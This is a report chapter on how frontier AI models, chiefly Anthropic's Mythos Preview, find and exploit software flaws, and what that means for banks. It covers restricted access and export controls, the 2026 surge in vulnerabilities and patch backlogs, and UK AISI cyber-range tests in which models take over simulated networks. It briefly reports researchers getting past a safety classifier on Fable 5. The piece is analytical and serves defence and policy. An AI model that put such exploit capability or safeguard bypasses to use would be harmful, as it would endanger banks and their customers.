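The team searched for several weeks, mainly in open-source software, and reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, and has since been patched.

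A thousand runs on OpenBSD found the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings for less than $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer price. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost about $500 before anybody checked it. The smart-contract comparison assumed $5,000 for a few days of a specialist's work, and at that rate $20,000 would pay for about two weeks of one person's time. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

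Another flaw matters more to banks that rent computing power. Cloud providers run many customers' systems on the same machine and rely on a program called a virtual machine monitor to keep them apart. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such program that would let a customer's system write into the host machine's memory, but the model did not manage to build a working exploit.

Anthropic hired security contractors to check the model's severity ratings. They reviewed 198 of its reports by hand, giving the same rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues inferred that, if the pattern held, the remaining findings included more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. This inference is plausible but uncertain, because the team sends its most severe findings to the contractors first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

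Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic would not describe the rest. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld reports. When a report comes out, anyone can compute its fingerprint and confirm that Anthropic had the same document in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw is real or serious.

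Comparisons with earlier models are easier to interpret. The team tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same set of Firefox flaws, all of which Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so these figures overstate what either model could do to a real user.

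The other comparison covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded each crash on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the mildest level and about 100 at the next. Mythos Preview caused 595 across those two levels, a little over twice as many. At the top level, where an attacker takes full control of the program, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten, still a small number for about a thousand projects.

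The model also lets people with less skill exploit software flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. This ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, without specific training for such work, so the ESRB expects that a model trained deliberately to find weaknesses could do even better.

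### A head start for selected defenders

Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that they restricted Mythos Preview mainly because they worried it could turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. They were less concerned about its ability to find flaws. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to use that time.

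According to Anthropic, Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, CrowdStrike and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Giving software makers priority was efficient because a fix from Microsoft protects every bank that installs it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Many of these new organisations ran power, water, health or communications services.

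OpenAI launched a comparable programme called Daybreak and lets vetted security specialists apply for its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. The ESRB observes that some of these arrangements admitted only a small group, while others used tiers to admit more people.

Bankers and officials reacted quickly in April. Regulators and policymakers warned about Mythos at the International Monetary Fund's spring meeting, according to CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, and banks around the world rushed to test it. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that German banks consulted the authorities and security experts. *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an email, released under access-to-information rules, in which the regulator named the model to banks'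 technology chiefs. The European Central Bank arranged calls with banks' chief risk officers. Its president, Christine Lagarde, described Anthropic as responsible but said that in the wrong hands the model "could be really bad", The Next Web reported.

### Who may use the model

European officials soon objected that the head start had gone mostly to Americans. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, asked for all relevant institutions to have access to Mythos, to avoid "competitive distortions" (Bloomberg Government, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, wanted the European Commission and national governments to ask the United States directly (The Next Web, *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*). Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, repeated the demand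 before a meeting of euro-area finance ministers on 4 May (The Star, *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences*, 2026).

Their case rests on software the Glasswing partners don't maintain. A European bank benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but Microsoft won't search the bank's own payment programs for flaws, or the ageing system a local supplier wrote for it. The bank needs a capable model for that work, and American competitors could start months earlier.

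Anthropic's caution was also reasonable, because each new user is another place from which the model or a login could leak. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and about 18% with 200. Whether the added risk is worthwhile depends on how many flaws the new users would repair and how soon attackers would obtain a similar model anyway. If attackers would have one within a year, a long delay would provide little protection.

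The American government had blocked an earlier plan to add about 70 organisations, according to Yellow's *Eurogroup Demands Mythos Access As Anthropic AI Finds OS Zero-Days*, though Anthropic announced its larger expansion a few weeks later. OpenAI took advantage of the gap. Payment Expert (2026) reports that George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission and member states promising help.

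On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. It was the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but with much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI programs called classifiers screened each conversation and blocked requests that looked like help with an attack. They also blocked many legitimate requests, because a request to find a flaw and repair it looks much like one from an attacker. In a hypothetical case where Fable receives 100,000 security questions a day, 100 of them from criminals, a filter that catches 99% of the criminals' questions and wrongly blocks 10% of the others stops 99 dangerous requests and nearly 10,000 harmless ones.

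Three days later, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable to everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving foreign nationals access, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them.

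Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that a narrow bypass should not force a company to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. This is a good argument against treating this particular bypass as an emergency, but it is worrying for banks because it means that ordinary models on open sale could already do the same work.

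Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Foreign users of Mythos had to wait longer. The ESRB's July note describes Glasswing as effectively halted and links this to the export controls, which had ended by then. But Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing access for others with the government. British banks could not use the model in mid-July, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after more than three months of negotiation. By then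 Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it gave to neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). A British government source quoted in ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) feared that the institute would lose access to the newest models altogether.

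Vetted organisations can now apply for the current version, Mythos 5.2, through Anthropic's verification programmes, and the public can use its safeguarded counterpart, Fable 5.2. The results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest how quickly the ability restricted in April has become ordinary. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. Opus 5.5, from the company's regular line of models, scores 67.6% with its safeguards off, and Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3%. The comparison assumes that the tasks stayed the same.

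Access has become easier, but the ESRB's warning that European institutions cannot assume they will get future models early still seems right. A bank that builds its search for flaws around one American model takes on another third-party provider, and in June a government order stopped that provider's service in an evening.

### A sudden jump or the next step

Anthropic's researchers called Mythos Preview a watershed for computer security. The company had commercial reasons to make its product sound powerful and controlled most of the evidence, so independent assessments are especially important.

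The most careful assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines about fifteen security tests into one index and compares Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, which would have reached the same level around November 2026. Epoch's 90% range is 3 to 13 months, so the model was very likely ahead of the trend, but how far ahead is uncertain.

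Some commentators noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch attributed this partly to an early version of Mythos Preview, whose performance was close to GPT-5.5's, and partly to tests that were too easy to distinguish the two models. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap.

Those tests mostly measure the ability to build exploits. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview had made a leap in finding flaws. Reports of severe flaws from 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching, which would uncover more flaws even with an unchanged model. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had displayed. Recognising those flaws is easier than finding unknown ones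 in a large program, but it suggests that part of the ability was already widespread.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a data-transfer component that specialists had audited heavily and its maintainers had already searched with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real vulnerabilities, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. The result from one project isn't conclusive, and curl was unusually clean. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

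Epoch nevertheless rejected the idea that Mythos was merely hype. It thought the model produced fewer false reports and judged severity better, which saves people time checking reports. It also concluded that wide release of such a model would force everyone to patch much faster or suffer more successful attacks.

Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a committee of the US Congress in June that AI systems had been finding unknown flaws for nearly two years, and argued that there had been no sudden jump. One system found a flaw in the database program SQLite in summer 2024. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the models of spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that August. Meserole also cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best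 score on a well-known programming test would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%.

This evidence only partly supports Meserole. The programming test measures how well a model repairs ordinary software, and his other examples concern finding flaws. None of them measures how well a model builds exploits, which is where Epoch found the jump and where Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, compared with 181 times for Mythos Preview. Meserole conceded that the threat was real, especially for small operators with weak defences.

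Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos Preview "continues a long-term trend". *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, also points to a notable jump with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview. The most defensible reading is that finding flaws had been getting easier for some time, while turning them into attacks became easier quite suddenly in April.

### Is a serious flaw still costly to find?

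Banks assume that serious flaws are expensive to find. Whether they are right depends on the total cost of a search, whichever model does it, so the sceptics' evidence is little reassurance to banks. If older or smaller models could have found many of the same flaws, searching was already cheaper than banks supposed, and attackers can use a freely downloadable model without asking Anthropic or the American government for access.

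The assumption that software is secure has failed most clearly for memory errors in open-source code. For $10,000 to $20,000, and with no expert directing the work, Claude Mythos Preview produced dozens of findings in OpenBSD and several important ones in FFmpeg, although specialists had already examined both closely. People still had to check the results, but an attacker needs only one flaw that works. There is much less public evidence about closed programs and mistakes in business rules, so the cost of finding those flaws may not have fallen as far.

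After repeated searches and repairs of curl, a stronger model found almost nothing, and the next serious flaw there may take a lot of effort to find. This suggests that the same process could make it reasonable again to assume that software is secure. A bank can assume this only about code that someone has recently searched with a capable model and then repaired. A program's age is not enough, since OpenBSD's flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

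## The surge of AI-found flaws in 2026: finding them faster than they can be fixed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker writes a patch and users install it. In 2026 AI made finding flaws much faster, but most of the later steps still depended on people. By mid-November the public catalogue had gained more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice as many as in all of 2025. Banks have assumed that they have time to patch. That assumption has become less safe because banks have more patches to install and attackers can work out sooner what each patch repairs.

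### What the counts measure

The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries in 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Even after raising their estimate at mid-year, forecasters expected only about 66,000 for the whole of 2026, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

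Severe flaws increased too. Aldasoro and colleagues count about seven critical entries a day in 2018–21, ten in 2022–25, and almost 20 between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Microsoft fixed 163 flaws in April, 621 in July and 1,415 in October, according to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026). October's total exceeded Microsoft's total for any earlier full year. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft credits language models for the volume and that only one of the October flaws was already under attack. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 more in November. Oracle, whose software runs many banks, released 3,561 security fixes by the end of October, compared with 1,379 in 2025 (NDTV, *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them*,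 2026).

These counts depend on reporting practices as well as the number of flaws. Zero Day Clock points out that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, and Epoch AI (2026) reports that the Linux project began assigning them to thousands of routine bug fixes in 2024. But the Linux change had already inflated the 2025 total, so it can't explain why the total then doubled. VulnCheck's head of coordinated disclosure attributes most of the rise to AI. That is probably right, although few catalogue entries record how the flaw was found.

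The totals also overstate the work for users. A bank installs Microsoft's monthly Windows fixes as one package, whether the package repairs 100 flaws or 1,000. But a larger package changes more code, so it is more likely to break something.

### Thousands reported, hundreds fixed

The figures below, from Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard (2026), show where repairs stall for the flaws its models have found in open-source software.

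| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to a copy of the dashboard's text from Openwall (2026). Over the next five months or so, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

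VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixed flaws, taken from the detailed ledger behind the dashboard. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since early September, and VulnCheck calls the result a "staggering failure". But VulnCheck has also traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed, so the ledger is probably behind on recording repairs. Many of the unpatched reports were also recent. In October Anthropic launched an opt-in scanning service for open-source projects.

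Neither count includes the flaws that Glasswing's corporate partners repaired in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. The numbers support the narrower criticism that Anthropic can find flaws in volunteers' code much faster than the volunteers can repair them.

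### From a report to an installed patch

Someone first has to check that a reported flaw is real. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report, and says this human review limits the whole process. By November the firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates. Sending reports without review is faster for Anthropic but leaves the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck found that, of 34 such reports sent to curl, the maintainers had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. The maintainers had already closed their reward programme in January because AI-generated reports were swamping them, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026).

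A maintainer then has to write a fix that doesn't disrupt other users. Techzine reported in May that this took two weeks on average for serious flaws, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fix their own code faster because they can assign paid staff and release the fix themselves. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

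When the patch comes out, a bank has to find out whether it uses the affected software and how urgent the repair is. It now gets less help from official analysis. In April the US National Institute of Standards and Technology stopped fully analysing about 29,000 older entries in its catalogue of software flaws, according to NDTV. If the flaw is in a purchased product, the bank must also wait for its supplier.

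The next step is testing and approval. Financial rules require structured change management, testing, validation and risk assessment, and the ESRB acknowledges that these can slow defence. The CrowdStrike outage gave banks good reason to keep these checks. In September Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch to fix problems caused by its regular updates (Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026)). The chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks blamed recent outages partly on patches and configuration changes, according to IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026).

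Some legacy systems are never patched, because nobody makes patches for them any more or nobody dares to install one. Outside finance, for example, many supermarkets control their refrigeration with a device whose maker stopped issuing fixes in March. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it, one of which lets an attacker take complete control with a single request and no password. Clubic reports that the first attempted attack on VulnCheck's decoy machines came 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the American database. The owners' only options are to shield the device from the internet and to plan its replacement. A bank with an old payment program has the same two options, but replacing the program may take years.

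### How a backlog grows

Suppose a bank's staff can test and install 40 fixes a month. If 30 arrive each month, the staff keep up. If 120 arrive each month, the backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 480 after six months. A fix that arrives then will wait a year if the staff install fixes in the order they arrive.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If arrivals fall back to 30 a month, the staff can clear only ten fixes a month from the backlog, so clearing all 480 will take four years. If the bank had doubled its capacity to 80 at the start, the backlog would have reached 240, which the staff could then have cleared in about five months.

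In practice, banks deal with the most dangerous flaws first. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of catalogued flaws, so a typical month's 120 would include one or two that they exploit. If the bank's ranking placed nine out of ten of those among its first 40, it would miss about two a year. It would miss far more by working in order of arrival, which is why ranking has become so important. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed patching deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws under attack and machines reachable from the internet.

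Severity scores alone are a poor way to decide which flaws to fix first. Medium-severity flaws made up 6% of the flaws that attackers used to steal passwords and keys, but 23% of the recorded attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026). The ESRB adds that AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and a bank that assesses flaws one at a time could easily postpone fixing them all.

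### The time that banks used to have

The ESRB argues that banks' patching practices relied on two delays. Private disclosure gave software makers up to 90 days to prepare a patch, and attackers then needed time to build an exploit.

AI shortens the second delay, because an attacker can give a model the old and new versions of a program and ask which flaw the patch fixes. The ESRB reports that current models can then produce a usable attack in significantly less than a day. It warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers can work out the flaw and exploit it before an organisation can test and install the patch.

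Counting in days from the patch's release, the exposure window is

exposure = patch time − exploit time

where patch time is the day the user installs the patch and exploit time is the day attackers first have a working exploit. If the result is negative, the user was never exposed. The table applies this to a bank that tests for two weeks and to one that tests for three days.

| Attackers have an exploit | Exposure with 14 days of testing | Exposure with 3 days of testing |
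|---|---|---|
| 21 days after the patch | none | none |
| 10 days after | 4 days | none |
| 1 day after | 13 days | 2 days |
| 30 days before | 44 days | 33 days |

Two weeks of testing was reasonable when exploits took three weeks to develop. When they take one day, systems are exposed for nearly the whole testing period. Faster patching does little against an attacker who found the flaw first, as the last row shows.

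That case may become more common. AI tools have found several security bugs in OpenSSH, the remote-login program that the XZ attack targeted, that another researcher then found independently. Its developers now release fixes more often instead of saving them up (Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026)). In Anthropic's ledger, findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. If 50 teams were searching a popular program, and each had a 3% chance of finding a particular flaw within 90 days, the chance that at least one would find it would be 78%. Keeping a flaw private for a long time is therefore riskier than it used to be, but a shorter period gives volunteers less time to write the patch.

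In the first half of 2026, most attackers evidently still built exploits much more slowly than they could have. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in those months. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But attackers exploited about 200 newly published flaws within 31 days, almost the same number as in earlier periods, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Garrity warns that evidence of attacks often surfaces late.

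### Who gains from the surge

Whether AI leaves software safer depends on how fast people remove flaws and how fast new code adds them. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its makers find and repair a tenth of the remaining ones each month, and new code adds 20 a month. The total falls toward 200, the level at which the 20 flaws repaired each month equal the 20 added. If AI-written code triples the additions to 60, the total settles at 600. If repairs also slow to a twentieth a month, it settles at 1,200, which is more than the program had at the start.

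Optimists expect repairs to catch up eventually, because a program contains a finite number of flaws and each one fixed is gone for every user who updates. Curl, in which Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, is the best example so far. More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter in August urging companies to use a "defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that had accumulated for years (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic sell the tools for this work, but the ESRB, which doesn't, also expects AI to help defence more than attack in the long run.

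Pessimists doubt that the supply of flaws will run low soon. The security firm Echo had three leading models audit the same three open-source packages. Of the 121 potential flaws they reported, only one came from all three models and 100 came from a single model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. The small overlap suggests that many flaws remained unfound, and that a defender's model could easily miss what an attacker's model finds. However, each model ran only once, and some of the 121 were probably false alarms.

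Newer models also find flaws that older ones missed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested nine models on 21 known bugs, giving each model only the source code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of the gain may come from memory, because recent models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found zero, one and five. That improvement is smaller, but it still means that a program searched thoroughly last year may need searching again.

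Meanwhile, companies are adding code quickly. Kara Sprague runs HackerOne, which organises rewards for finding flaws. She argues that technology in use is less secure than a year ago because so much of the new code is AI-generated (IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity* (2026)). Her company profits when customers worry about flaws, and she gave no measurements to support her claim. The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term because banks' rules, suppliers and old systems slow down repair.

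Sceptics reply that most flaws never hurt anyone. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Many breaches begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee, which patching does not prevent.

The sceptics are right that not all 100,000 new flaws are dangerous, but at a constant exploitation rate of 1.4%, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones. Clubic reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its exploited list by mid-November. If Garrity's figure of 495 for the first half of the year was counted in the same way, additions rose from about 80 a month in that half to nearly 200 a month since. Additions to CISA's shorter list rose more slowly, from 245 in all of 2025 to 283 by early November 2026, an annual rate about a third higher.

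Stolen passwords are also partly a software problem, because a breach that investigators trace to a stolen key may have begun with an unpatched server. Attempts to steal passwords, keys and other credentials rose from about 1% of the exploitation that VulnCheck recorded in January to between 25% and 35% in September and October.

Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. If the optimists are right, each new model should find fewer serious flaws in programs such as curl and Firefox, which people have already searched and repaired. Monthly totals, such as Microsoft's, which fell in August and more than doubled in September, are a poor test of this because they depend on how much code people search. Testing the pessimists' case requires records of how long known flaws stay unpatched and how many newly found flaws are in recent AI-written code. If the sceptics are right, the number of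 exploited flaws should stay roughly level into 2027 after delayed reports of attacks are counted, and investigators should seldom trace stolen passwords to a software flaw.

The pessimists have the better case about banks for the next few years. Browsers and operating systems with automatic updates may well become safer, but banks also run supplier products and legacy systems that get fixes late or not at all, and an attacker can attack whichever is weakest.

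### Faster repairs and better code

AI can also write patches. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by the Shostack + Friends Blog. The blog contrasts this with the 97 patches in open-source projects and argues that models good enough to write software should be producing patches that work. The comparison is suggestive, but the open-source patches also had to wait for volunteers to review them. In the smart-contract tests, about half of the AI-written patches that stopped the attack also broke legitimate transactions. A bank that let a model draft every patch would still need people and tests to decide which ones to install.

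Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, prevent whole classes of mistakes. If PayRead, the invented payment program, were written in Rust, an overlong reference would produce an error or stop the program instead of spilling into neighbouring memory. An attacker might still interrupt payments, but could not take over the machine this way. Most of the CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors of this general kind, partly because its researchers looked for them. Rewriting a program in Rust does not correct a wrong rule for who may approve a payment, and the new code can contain new mistakes. The tools that enforce safety can also be flawed. In its tests, Anthropic found undisclosed bugs in the Rust compiler, which translates and checks Rust programs, and in the Linux component that checks small programs before they run inside the system's core.

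Replacing old bank code is harder because the code may be the only complete record of what the bank does. Suppose a 1985 program rounds interest differently for accounts opened before a certain date. A model can translate that rule into a modern language, but somebody at the bank has to find out whether it is a mistake or a promise to customers. In Anthropic's bug test, Mythos 5's review found 20 of the 21 bugs when the researchers told it the intended rules, but only 11 when it had to infer them from the code. Running the old and new programs side by side and comparing their results is a good check on the translation, but it also preserves any mistakes in the original.

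The strongest assurance comes from a machine-checked proof. A programmer states a property, such as that PayRead never writes outside its own memory whatever file it receives, and a checking program verifies every step of the argument that the property holds. Anthropic tested a looser method, in which a model tries to argue informally that the code obeys a rule and, in doing so, finds places where it doesn't. Mythos 5 found all 21 bugs this way when given the rule, but only eight when it had to work out the rule itself. Conventional fuzzing with a model's help found one bug with the rule and none without it.

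These results suggest that AI can make proofs much easier to write if people state the right properties. They do not show that a program is free of bugs, since an informal argument can contain mistakes that a proof checker would reject. Proofs are most practical for small parts of a program that rarely change and where a bug could do great damage, such as the code that reads payment files or verifies signatures. A proof of a large program would need revising every time somebody changed the parts it covered.

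### Is there still time to patch?

Banks have time to test patches for most flaws, because attackers never use them. Even among the flaws added to VulnCheck's exploited list in the first half of 2026, half were not known to be exploited until at least 80 days after publication, so a bank that tested for two weeks would usually have patched in time.

But the bank can't be sure beforehand which flaws will be the exceptions. Attackers were already using almost a quarter of those exploited flaws by the day of publication, and AI now lets them start within hours on almost any patch they choose. A bank like South in the PayRead example can no longer assume it has four weeks to test a patch for a program that strangers can reach.

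In November, American federal agencies had three days to fix an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already exploiting. A bank that can't patch that quickly needs another way to keep attackers away from the program, such as disconnecting it or filtering the traffic that reaches it. The bank has to prepare and test that method before the patch comes out.

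## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks: complete attacks without a human expert

An unpatched flaw usually gives an attacker control of one program on one machine. To steal money or stop payments, the attacker still has to get from there to the systems that handle them. Until recently this took skilled people hours, days or weeks, so banks could assume that few attackers could do it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI models, builds simulated networks, or cyber ranges, to see how much of this work a model can do alone. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of these networks from start to finish. By December two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they completed.

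### From one flaw to a break-in

Suppose an attacker takes over the machine that runs PayRead at South, the slower of the two invented banks. That machine can read customers' payment files but may not have permission to approve payments. The attacker has to gain more privileges, move to other machines and reach the payment system. A well-run bank puts a barrier at each stage, and failing to get past any one of them can end the attack.

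A long attack therefore requires high reliability at each step. If an attack has 32 steps and the attacker succeeds at each one 90% of the time, with no retries, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. That rises to 19% if the attacker succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and to 72% at 99%. Real attackers can often try again, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty. Even so, a modest improvement at each step can turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

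AI agents have had the same difficulty with long attacks. In *RangeFactory* (2026), a test on 1,148 simulated networks, agents that had gained a first foothold often failed to advance further, and larger networks made attacks more expensive. Aldasoro and colleagues still consider this kind of work unusually well suited to AI, because each step produces an error message, log entry or other output that shows at once whether it worked, and models learn quickly from such feedback. Defenders can use the same output to trace an intrusion.

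### Tests of single skills

AISI has about 95 narrow tasks in which a model must find and exploit a planted weakness and retrieve a hidden token. The tasks have four difficulty levels, the lowest of which suits someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks need roughly one to three years of experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

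Models passed fewer than 9% of the apprentice tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, when a model first completed an expert task (DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Aldasoro and colleagues report that by spring 2026, Mythos Preview was passing 68.6% of expert tasks and GPT-5.5 was passing 71.4%. AISI had initially reported a 73% pass rate for Mythos Preview, so these scores do not establish which model was better.

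AISI also estimates the length of task each model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take an expert about 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the task length for leading models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained in May. Task length would multiply by about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and by about 5.9 at the second.

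The faster estimate is fairly robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, and the research group METR found a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this trend, but the test had become too easy to show precisely by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

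### The Last Ones

A model that passes tests of single skills may not be able to combine them. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute began building its own simulated networks because the narrow tasks were too simple and unrealistic and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a connection to the network and must reach a protected internal database and remove sensitive data. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The steps form nine milestones, and the score depends on how far the model gets, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Each run may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text or code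 that a model reads and writes.

| Models | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Models released in late 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

The first row comes from the ESRB, and the next two from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but its results varied widely between runs. Three runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

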